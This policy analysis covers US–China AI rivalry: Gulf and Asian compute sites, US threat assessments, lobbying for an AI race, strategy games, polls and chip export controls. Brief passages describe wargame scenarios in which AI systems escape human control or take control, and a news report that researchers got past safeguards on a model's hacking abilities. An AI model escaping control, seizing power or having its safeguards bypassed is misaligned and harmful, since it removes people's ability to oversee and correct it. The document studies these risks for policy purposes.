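There is much stronger evidence that third-country programmes enlarge the market for American suppliers. Nearly every chip in the table comes from an American company. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm after a trade deal with Washington. Fakti.bg reports that public money for the gigafactories will cover only the AI chips. If so, most of the €10 billion Europe would spend to become more technologically independent would go to American chipmakers.

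Fear of American control has brought work to American companies. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to help fund Mistral's data centres, and analysts in Raconteur's *Microsoft, Samsung expand presence in Europe’s sovereign AI market with Mistral deals* thought Microsoft wanted to supply customers who insist on sovereign AI. According to Nolan, only about a tenth of contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard under the EU's proposed cloud rules.

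Sales do not automatically bring influence. The Trump administration wants allies to adopt American chips, cloud services and models together. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the June order damaged this effort by adding to other countries' frustration with the United States. China could benefit from that frustration because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. These models spread easily, even into national programmes. In January 2026, South Korea dropped the internet company Naver from its national model contest, partly because Naver's entry included a component from Alibaba's Qwen. A country may therefore run Chinese models on American chips and depend on both powers.

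### Somewhere else to build

If the United States and China agreed to restrain frontier training at home, developers could try to move it abroad. The Gulf has the most suitable sites. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would support about 900,000 H100 equivalents, three-quarters of the capacity of Colossus 2. OpenAI would already be an operator there. Chinese companies rent capacity in Malaysia and Indonesia. An agreement that limited only training within the United States and China would not cover any of this foreign capacity.

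Other states' dependence on American chips makes the problem smaller, because Washington can attach conditions to the sale and maintenance of new chips. But this protects the United States more than China, which would have to trust Washington to police American companies' foreign sites and could do little to police them itself. Beijing would probably insist that any limit cover all the chips a company owns or rents, wherever they are, and that host countries admit inspectors.

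States that could train frontier models themselves would pose a different problem, because each would be another rival that might keep building. In the assurance game described earlier, restraint is the better choice if a state thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. Suppose Washington puts that chance at 75% for China, which is enough to justify restraint if China is the only rival. Now add two other capable states, each 90% likely to hold back. If one builder is enough to make the arrangement fail and the three states choose independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 61%, which is too low to justify restraint. No third state could train frontier models by itself by late 2026, so an agreement made soon would need host countries' cooperation more than their own promises to stop.

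## Official assessments and the people who shape them

The United States publishes more of what it believes about rivals' AI than any other government. Its public assessments omit their secret sources and sometimes doubts about their conclusions.

### The Annual Threat Assessment

Every year the American intelligence agencies give Congress a public report on the main threats to the country. In the March 2026 edition, the agencies call China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and say it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). They say China is spreading AI at home and abroad with the help of a large talent pool, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships.

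The U.S. Intelligence Community's *2024 Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) listed AI as one of several Chinese technology priorities, alongside energy, biotechnology, quantum science and semiconductors. The agencies also expected China to have trouble mass-producing the best chips without the most advanced lithography machines. In 2025 they wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found AI far more prominent in the 2026 edition than in either of the previous two.

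The 2030 date matches the goal that China's State Council published in 2017, so finding it required no secret intelligence. In their 2026 edition, the agencies don't estimate how many months China is behind, how much compute it has, or whether it would slow down if the United States did.

The 2026 edition's passage on Chinese AI also doesn't indicate how sure the analysts are. American analysts have standard terms for likelihood, in which "probably" means a chance of 55–80% and "almost certainly" means 95–99%. The edition uses both terms often, for instance in the judgment that Chinese officials probably fear a planned American missile shield, but the passage on Chinese AI uses neither and cites no evidence. A classified version may include likelihood terms and evidence.

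The agencies make only one claim about how rival programmes affect each other, which is that American leadership in AI "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems". They give no example, and commercial demand could explain much of that building. Elsewhere in the report, they warn that better American satellites will create a security dilemma for competitors and probably push them towards new weapons, but they do not use the term "security dilemma" for AI.

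Politics may affect what goes into these reports. Defense One noted that the 2026 edition barely mentions the use of AI in disinformation and election interference, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at length in 2024. In the intervening period, the Trump administration dismantled federal work against misinformation. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove that anyone ordered the change.

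Two other agencies, CAISI and its British counterpart, were more precise. They estimated in months how far behind Chinese models were, and both published their test results. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power also judged that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap in language models.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to monitor relations with China, and leaders of both parties appoint its members. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Leland Miller said that the staff often tell members the evidence does not support a claim. Fellow commissioner Mike Kuiken, who had read classified intelligence for years as a Senate aide, was amazed at how much the staff found in open sources. Outsiders can therefore check much of the Commission's work. But its members see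 their job as alerting Congress to distant problems, which gives them more reason to warn early than to report that a threat has shrunk.

The Commission published its 2024 report on 19 November with 32 recommendations, according to SpaceNews. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners wanted multi-year government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the necessary supplies. They presented little evidence that China had started such a programme. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who spoke to the press about the proposal, was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces.

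A year later the commissioners had other priorities. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal for a single body to run export controls and sanctions. Their main technology proposal was for quantum computing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes them on the power awaiting "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)".

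The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the whole AI supply chain. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commissioners found that Chinese chipmakers still trailed American ones and that the gap in compute remained significant, mainly because of export controls. Outsiders can compare that finding with their own chip counts, but they had no similar way to check the assumption of a race to AGI in 2024.

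### The DeepSeek surprise

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, who had chaired a national commission on AI, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China. By December he was saying China had caught up remarkably in six months. He had good reason to change his mind. DeepSeek had previewed a reasoning model in November, and on 26 December published its V3 model with a detailed technical report.

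Most politicians and investors noticed only after DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier and released it in full in December. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered.

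Much of the alarm came from the $5.6 million figure for training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek reported that the training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and the figure assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour. With the 2,048 chips the company used, training would have taken about 57 days. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek did have a cost advantage, but it was much smaller than the headlines implied.

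President Trump called DeepSeek's release of R1 a wake-up call for American industry. His AI adviser, David Sacks, cited evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. But two of the administration's best-known AI decisions that month came too early to be responses to the market panic. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 came out, and announced Stargate the next day, almost a week before Nvidia's shares fell.

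Several common conclusions from that week have aged badly:

- **China has caught up.** On Epoch AI's scale, DeepSeek's flagship of April 2026 was further behind the American frontier than R1 had been.
- **Frontier AI no longer needs many chips.** American companies went on to spend far more on data centres, and Chinese developers still complain of a shortage of compute.
- **Export controls have failed.** Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, so V3 was not a fair test of the stricter rules that followed.

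The claim about distillation has lasted longer. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If this is right, a slowdown by American developers would also slow Chinese developers, which would have less to copy. But proof that a company copied a model's outputs does not show how much worse its own model would have been without them.

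The two committees have firmer evidence that Americans use Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports their finding that in August 60% of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure covers only one service, whose customers may care more about price than most users do. Uren finds the committees vague about security, because they warn of growing risks that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and almost no test result could count against that warning.

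Three days earlier, the House committee on China had published its own report on how China acquires AI technology. *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026), a news agency story, quotes the committee's claim that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications". That aim is more ambitious than the mainly economic one Chan described to the House in April.

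### Who promotes the race

Many American warnings about China come from companies that sell AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues examined their role in a study published in April 2026. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of his co-authors, covers much of the study's material and follows public statements, official reports, contracts and careers from 2017 onwards.

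Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked on that commission, helped bring about the 2022 chip controls.

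A history of this kind can establish who made the argument and what they stood to gain. It shows much less clearly how far they changed anyone's mind, since the Pentagon might have bought the software anyway. An official estimate that changed after lobbying, when the evidence had not, would be a stronger sign of influence. The idea of a race has also been used to support very different policies. Biden's officials used it to justify restrictions on chips, while the technology industry used it under Trump to argue for less regulation.

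Many people who believe in the race have no product to sell. Transformer accepts that some are sincere and have legitimate concerns, and Matheny had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Philanthropy also complicates the commercial explanation. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that helped shape Biden's policy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the magazine discloses, so critics and believers draw on some of the same money.

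Sincere beliefs can still be wrong. The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb had no commercial motive, but they greatly overestimated the German programme.

### Why a measured lead may not reassure

Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the question is partly psychological. China keeps coming out months behind in tests, but people then point to its other strengths as signs that it is about to catch up.

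A measured lead gives a rough estimate of how long a country could slow down before its rival catches up. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and cuts its pace by half, while China keeps going at full speed. China gains half a month every month and draws level after 16 months. A cautious official who thought the estimate could be wrong by four months might count on a lead of only four, which would last eight months at half speed. Qian argues that few people in the debate reason this way, because they think the contest involves more than the measured lead.

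She examines six supposed Chinese advantages. Three are inputs:

| Supposed advantage | Why people worry | Qian's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | China trains many engineers, and some prominent researchers have returned from America | Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 |
| Electricity | China generates about twice as much as the United States | Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips |
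| Data | The state has extensive surveillance data | Developers in both countries train largely on the same internet, and progress increasingly depends on specialised data that Chinese companies still buy |

The other three are commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and adoption across the economy. Qian thinks people often mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements, resources for usable capability, and a few striking examples for the whole country.

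Her argument about electricity is convincing where it rests on the chip shortage. Her point that China has less electricity per person matters little, because a data centre needs spare power nearby rather than a high national average. The talent figures leave out researchers who never went to America, including much of DeepSeek's staff. These weaknesses don't undo her main conclusion that none of the three inputs would let China overtake the United States during a short slowdown.

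Adoption is a harder case for her. An official who cares most about factories or armed forces could accept every test result and still worry, because China might gain more from slightly weaker models that it uses more widely. Luong adds that open models lower the compute needed to put AI to work, so even successful controls on training compute might not prevent China from gaining in this way. A wider lead at the frontier would not reassure such an official, but slowing frontier training would not necessarily make the problem worse.

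### What Beijing believes

China publishes nothing like the Annual Threat Assessment, and very little is known of how its government officially rates American AI. The clearest public statement from its leadership came in April 2025, when Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China must face up to its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts, but he did not estimate how large those gaps were.

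Chinese replies to American assessments are no more informative. StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S* reported that, after the 2025 threat assessment, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu said Washington had long "hyped up" the China threat to preserve its military hegemony. His reply answers an accusation but does not reveal what Chinese analysts think American companies can do.

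Officials' actions offer a few hints about their assessments. In November 2026, a bulletin listed in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Research* described proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models. Officials who wanted these rules presumably think Chinese models are worth protecting, although they may also want something to bargain with.

The fullest public account of Beijing's views comes from American intelligence. The agencies wrote in 2026 that Beijing was deeply suspicious of Washington and had long seen it as trying to contain China's rise. They also thought that Chinese leaders would reduce tension when this protected their interests or gave China time to grow stronger. If so, Beijing might see an American offer to slow down together as another attempt at containment. If China accepted, Washington might suspect that it only wanted time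 to grow stronger. But this is one rival's description of the other's beliefs, and no public Chinese document would let an outsider check it.

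## Strategy games and opinion surveys

Researchers cannot watch leaders in Washington or Beijing decide how to respond to a rival's AI programme, but they can ask other people to play those leaders in a strategy game, or survey the public about what its government should do. Both methods show how people reason from a given description of a rival. Researchers have to vary the description to find out whether it changes people's choices, and few have done so.

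### Games about rival programmes

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which people act out decisions while a facilitator runs the imaginary world. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), typically four teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and AI companies. Teams can make secret moves, so each knows only part of what its rivals are doing. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years.

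In the strategy games, the companies generally ended up racing. They stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system. This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect from real states, but a player who orders a missile strike risks nothing, so the games provide little evidence against critics of that prediction.

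Facilitators' experience is good evidence that something can happen in the game, but weaker evidence of how often it happens or why. Results also depend on the individual players. In one five-player game, the person playing China already knew the game, secretly committed large resources from the start and gained a powerful cyber advantage. A newcomer might have played China differently.

RAND has run a larger series, "Day After AGI". Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, which implies an average of about 13 to 14 players per run. In most of the published sessions, players act as the US president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis.

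RAND's "Two Moonshots" scenario comes closest to testing how a rival's programme affects a government. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs, in which players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy rules, and looked for ways to give American developers access to sensitive or even classified data.

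Players disagreed about whether to race. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who stressed the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected AGI to give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first also took riskier options more seriously. All of them had heard the same news about China, so their disagreement was mostly about the payoffs, as it is in the formal models.

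The Chinese programme was part of the scenario in all six runs, so nobody can tell what the players would have advised without it, or if China had offered a halt that inspectors could check. Players wanted to test the technical claims behind the 12-month deadline. They might also have asked how large $200 billion was, since four American cloud companies planned to spend more than three times as much in 2026 alone. Six runs are too few to estimate how often officials would choose to race. If five of the six groups had done so, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 36% to almost 100%.

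*Infinite Potential*, a second report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four runs of another RAND scenario, "Robot Insurgency". Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled 33. In the scenario, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

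Players thought these responses were incompatible, so a belief about China's responsibility for an attack could reverse their advice. This is the clearest effect of information in any of the games, but the belief was not about whether China was still building AI. The evidence is also limited to what players said they would do in each case. RAND did not give different groups different answers about responsibility and compare their decisions.

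Two exercises in the AI Futures series varied which government wanted to pause AI development. In one, the American government was unusually worried about AI and led an international agreement to pause. China accepted because it would otherwise lose the race. In the other, the Chinese government was worried and wanted a pause, but it had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and unwilling to stop. China could not win over even economic partners such as Brazil, and the AI systems eventually took control.

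The comparison suggests that a pause depends more on the leader's willingness than on the follower's. That is plausible, but the evidence is only one game of each kind, and the scenarios fixed much of each government's attitude in advance. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which left China little time to bargain. One organiser thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal.

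More recent official exercises have mostly dealt with problems other than whether to keep building frontier models. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis. Breaking Defense reported that the US Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to a game set in 2027, in which an adversary used AI to attack military networks. In August 2026, CNAS (2026) was still recommending an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene against China's development of advanced AI.

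### Who plays, and who writes the script

In the two RAND scenarios, a script determines China's actions, so players who recommend restraint cannot find out whether China would also show restraint. The best argument for restraint in the formal models depends on China doing so.

Having a team of Americans play China only partly solves the problem. In a 2024 game about Taiwan, the China team acted more aggressively against an AI-led American team because it thought that team wanted to minimise confrontation. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) warns of possible mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign officials think as we do. Chinese players could reduce this risk, but serving officials might be unwilling to reveal how they would really react.

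RAND chose its players for their careers and knowledge, and partly for their work on or interest in AI. They are better informed than a random sample, but may also be more likely to think that AGI is close and decisive. Organisers can have the same bias. The programme's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who is known for his concern about catastrophic risks from AI, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. But a scenario that gives China a 12-month deadline for AGI leaves players little opportunity to conclude that there is no race.

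These problems are serious for anyone forecasting what leaders will do, but less serious for RAND, whose goal, Girven says, is preparedness rather than prediction. An exercise can show that officials have no quick way to check a claim about AGI, even if a real crisis would differ from the one in the exercise.

### Polls about leadership and regulation

Surveys reach many more people than games, though few respondents have thought about the subject at length. Pew Research Center (2026) polled American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Three times as many said that China was more advanced in AI as said that the United States was, and many were unsure. Tests of models and counts of chips both suggest that the United States is ahead. People in several countries allied with the United States also increasingly see China as the leader, according to the POLITICO article *People around the world see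 a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026).

Americans' belief that a rival is ahead does not seem to have produced overwhelming support for a race. Only 43% of Pew's respondents said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Republicans cared more than Democrats, by 54% to 34%.

The way a survey asks its question can change the impression its results give. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* used a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), while Pew used verbal labels. The majority in RAND's headline and Pew's 43% may therefore reflect much the same public opinion.

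Respondents tend to favour regulation when polls ask them to weigh it against leadership in AI. In April 2026, most American voters chose stricter AI rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. In an earlier poll reported by TIME, large majorities were sceptical of racing China without domestic regulation. A voter could reject an unregulated race and still want American companies to keep building under some rules.

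Sponsors' interests also affect which comparisons reach the public. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include actors, musicians and writers who want limits on AI. More people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. But people can support both, so the gap does not show which they would give up if they had to choose.

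None of these polls can show whether news about China changes anyone's mind, because people who think China is ahead may differ from others in age, party or interest in technology. Repeated polls could provide slightly better evidence by showing whether opinion moved after an event such as DeepSeek's release of R1, though other news that week could have moved it too. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey that asked Americans over 82 weeks how much they supported or opposed the development of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average support never fell below the midpoint.

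### Experiments that vary the message

A survey experiment avoids this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different things to read. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most relevant one on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults in 2018, and published it in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that an AI arms race was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars. One group read nothing more. The other three read a short news article with one of these messages:

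- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior security official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase that risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other.

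Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing support for more military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China and Hawking's appeal had little effect, although Hawking's appeal described the same danger as Musk's warning. The two warnings differed in both speaker and wording, so it is hard to say why their effects were so different.

This is weak evidence that a rival's programme fails to increase support for spending. All respondents had already read that China was investing billions, so the experiment tested the effect of an added argument, not of the news itself. Each group also had only about 500 people, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups' percentages is around six points, and a smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed. In 2018 few respondents had used anything like a modern chatbot, so their answers may be a poor guide to opinion now.

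Zhang and Dafoe also asked people to rate either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. Of those asked about the United States, 46% rated its research above average or the best in the world, compared with 52% of those asked about China. GovAI recommended further research on how opinion changes when people are given accurate information about the two countries' capabilities, which would be closer to the decision governments face than another test of slogans.

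Researchers could test this directly by telling one random group that China was still training larger models, telling another that it had stopped and allowed inspections, and telling a third nothing about China. They could then measure support for public spending, regulation and an American pause in each group. A large study of this kind is feasible, since Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on AI's economic effects. A comparison of two equal groups from a sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

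### Chinese respondents

Almost all of this evidence comes from Americans. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) is an exception. It uses a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries to compare support for different military uses of AI, including uses that leave humans with less control. The survey does not vary what respondents know about a rival's programme, so it cannot show whether American building makes Chinese people want their country to build more.

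Chinese survey answers on military subjects also need careful interpretation. A respondent who fears that the authorities could trace an answer may claim to support official policy or choose a neutral option. High reported support could therefore reflect real enthusiasm, fear or both.

A list experiment gives respondents some protection when a question is sensitive. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. Half see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "China should slow its AI development if the United States does." If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which individuals do.

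That privacy makes the estimate less precise. A sample of 1,000 Chinese respondents, the average per country in the Ipsos survey, would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points if opinion on the harmless statements were evenly split. Researchers would need to compare at least two such estimates to measure how American restraint affected support for a Chinese slowdown, which would take several thousand respondents.

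## Chip export controls and the responses to them

The American export controls on AI chips are the best-documented government decisions about a rival's AI capacity. The rules and their official aims are public, and the US government has changed the rules often enough for outsiders to see how companies and the Chinese government responded to each version.

### Tighter rules and new ways round them

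On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, issued the first broad controls on chip exports to China. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) explains that the rules also covered some foreign products that depend on American technology, and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. The stated concern was China's military and surveillance capabilities.

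| Date | What the change covered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools | Nvidia sold China the H800, with slower connections between chips |
| October 2023 | Weaker chips, more tools, sales to about 40 countries, and Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more tools | Chinese companies drew on stockpiled memory |
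| January 2025 | Chip sales worldwide, and the weights of some closed models | Trump's officials dropped the rule in May 2025 |
| January 2026 | Permission to sell the H200 to China, case by case | Very few exports by July |
| November 2026 | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and sales to five more countries | China threatened countermeasures |

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The 2022 rule restricted a powerful chip only if it also exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that exchange to make the H800. In 2023 BIS replaced this test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area, according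 to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20 with fast memory and a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, one of the new limits.

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to what China needs to make its own AI chips. Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024) lists new controls on high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related software. A month later, the outgoing Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for chip sales across much of the world. Nvidia called the framework "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

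Trump has both tightened and loosened the controls. His officials stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. For these sales, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an American laboratory to test samples from each shipment, prohibits sales that would delay American orders, and limits China to half as many of a given chip as American customers receive. BIS justified the policy in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

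An official told lawmakers in July 2026 that very few of the newly permitted chips had gone to China, as Duncan reported in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*. The American conditions and Beijing's pressure on its companies not to buy may both have slowed some sales. An analyst counting American licences would have overstated how many chips China received.

### The rule on rented chips

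Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not legally import. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity because the supplier shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill.

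BIS released a rule of its own on 16 November, just before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. BIS published it as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 19 November, the day of the meeting, and gave its aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main terms:

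- **New chips for data centres.** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that share work count together.
- **Existing services.** Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.
- **Five more countries.** Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the user's parent company is American and the supplier files monthly reports.
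- **An exclusion.** Computing that only runs commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, needs no licence if the company files information with BIS.

Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s or, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* estimates, about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, roughly a sixth of the compute used to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The limit is low enough to cover almost any site where a Chinese company could train a leading model. But BIS will judge applications case by case, and The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not said which factors it will consider. If BIS approves most applications, the rule's main effect will be better records of who rents which chips.

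The timing had more to do with a scandal in Washington than with a new estimate of Chinese capacity. US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, diverted Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to act.

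Days later BIS released the rule and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back earlier restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Estimates of Chinese renting help explain why officials wanted a rule, but they had been public for months, so they don't explain why officials issued it that week.

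### From chips to models

Five months earlier, Commerce had applied export law to AI models themselves, in the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order imposed a licence requirement, for which Commerce cited its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new legal claims in the order: that a model falls under export law, and that letting someone use it counts as exporting it.

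AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the US order limiting foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models. An American company prompted the order by warning that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported Anthropic's objection that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the limits on Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the order four days later after a review.

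An order that restricts access by nationality is a poor defence against distillation. Anthropic says Chinese developers copy American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and the people who open those accounts could also lie about their nationality.

The November rule formally removed the unenforced 2025 control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Orders to individual companies are the only method Washington has used to restrict a frontier model.

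### Fewer chips now, more reason to make them

Export controls reduce the number of chips that China can use now, but they also give it more reason to make its own, ban foreign ones from state projects, smuggle chips in and rent them abroad. The balance between these effects can change. Suppose, as an invented example, that without controls China would buy 200,000 foreign AI chips a year and make 50,000, with its own output growing by 30% a year. With controls, it buys only 50,000 foreign chips a year, but it works harder to make its own, and its output grows by 60% a year.

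After three years, China gets about 255,000 chips a year with controls, compared with 310,000 without them. After four years, it gets 378,000 with controls and 343,000 without. If limits on tools and memory hold the growth of Chinese output to 40%, China doesn't exceed the no-controls figure until the seventh year. Controls on chipmaking tools therefore largely determine how long controls on chips stay useful.

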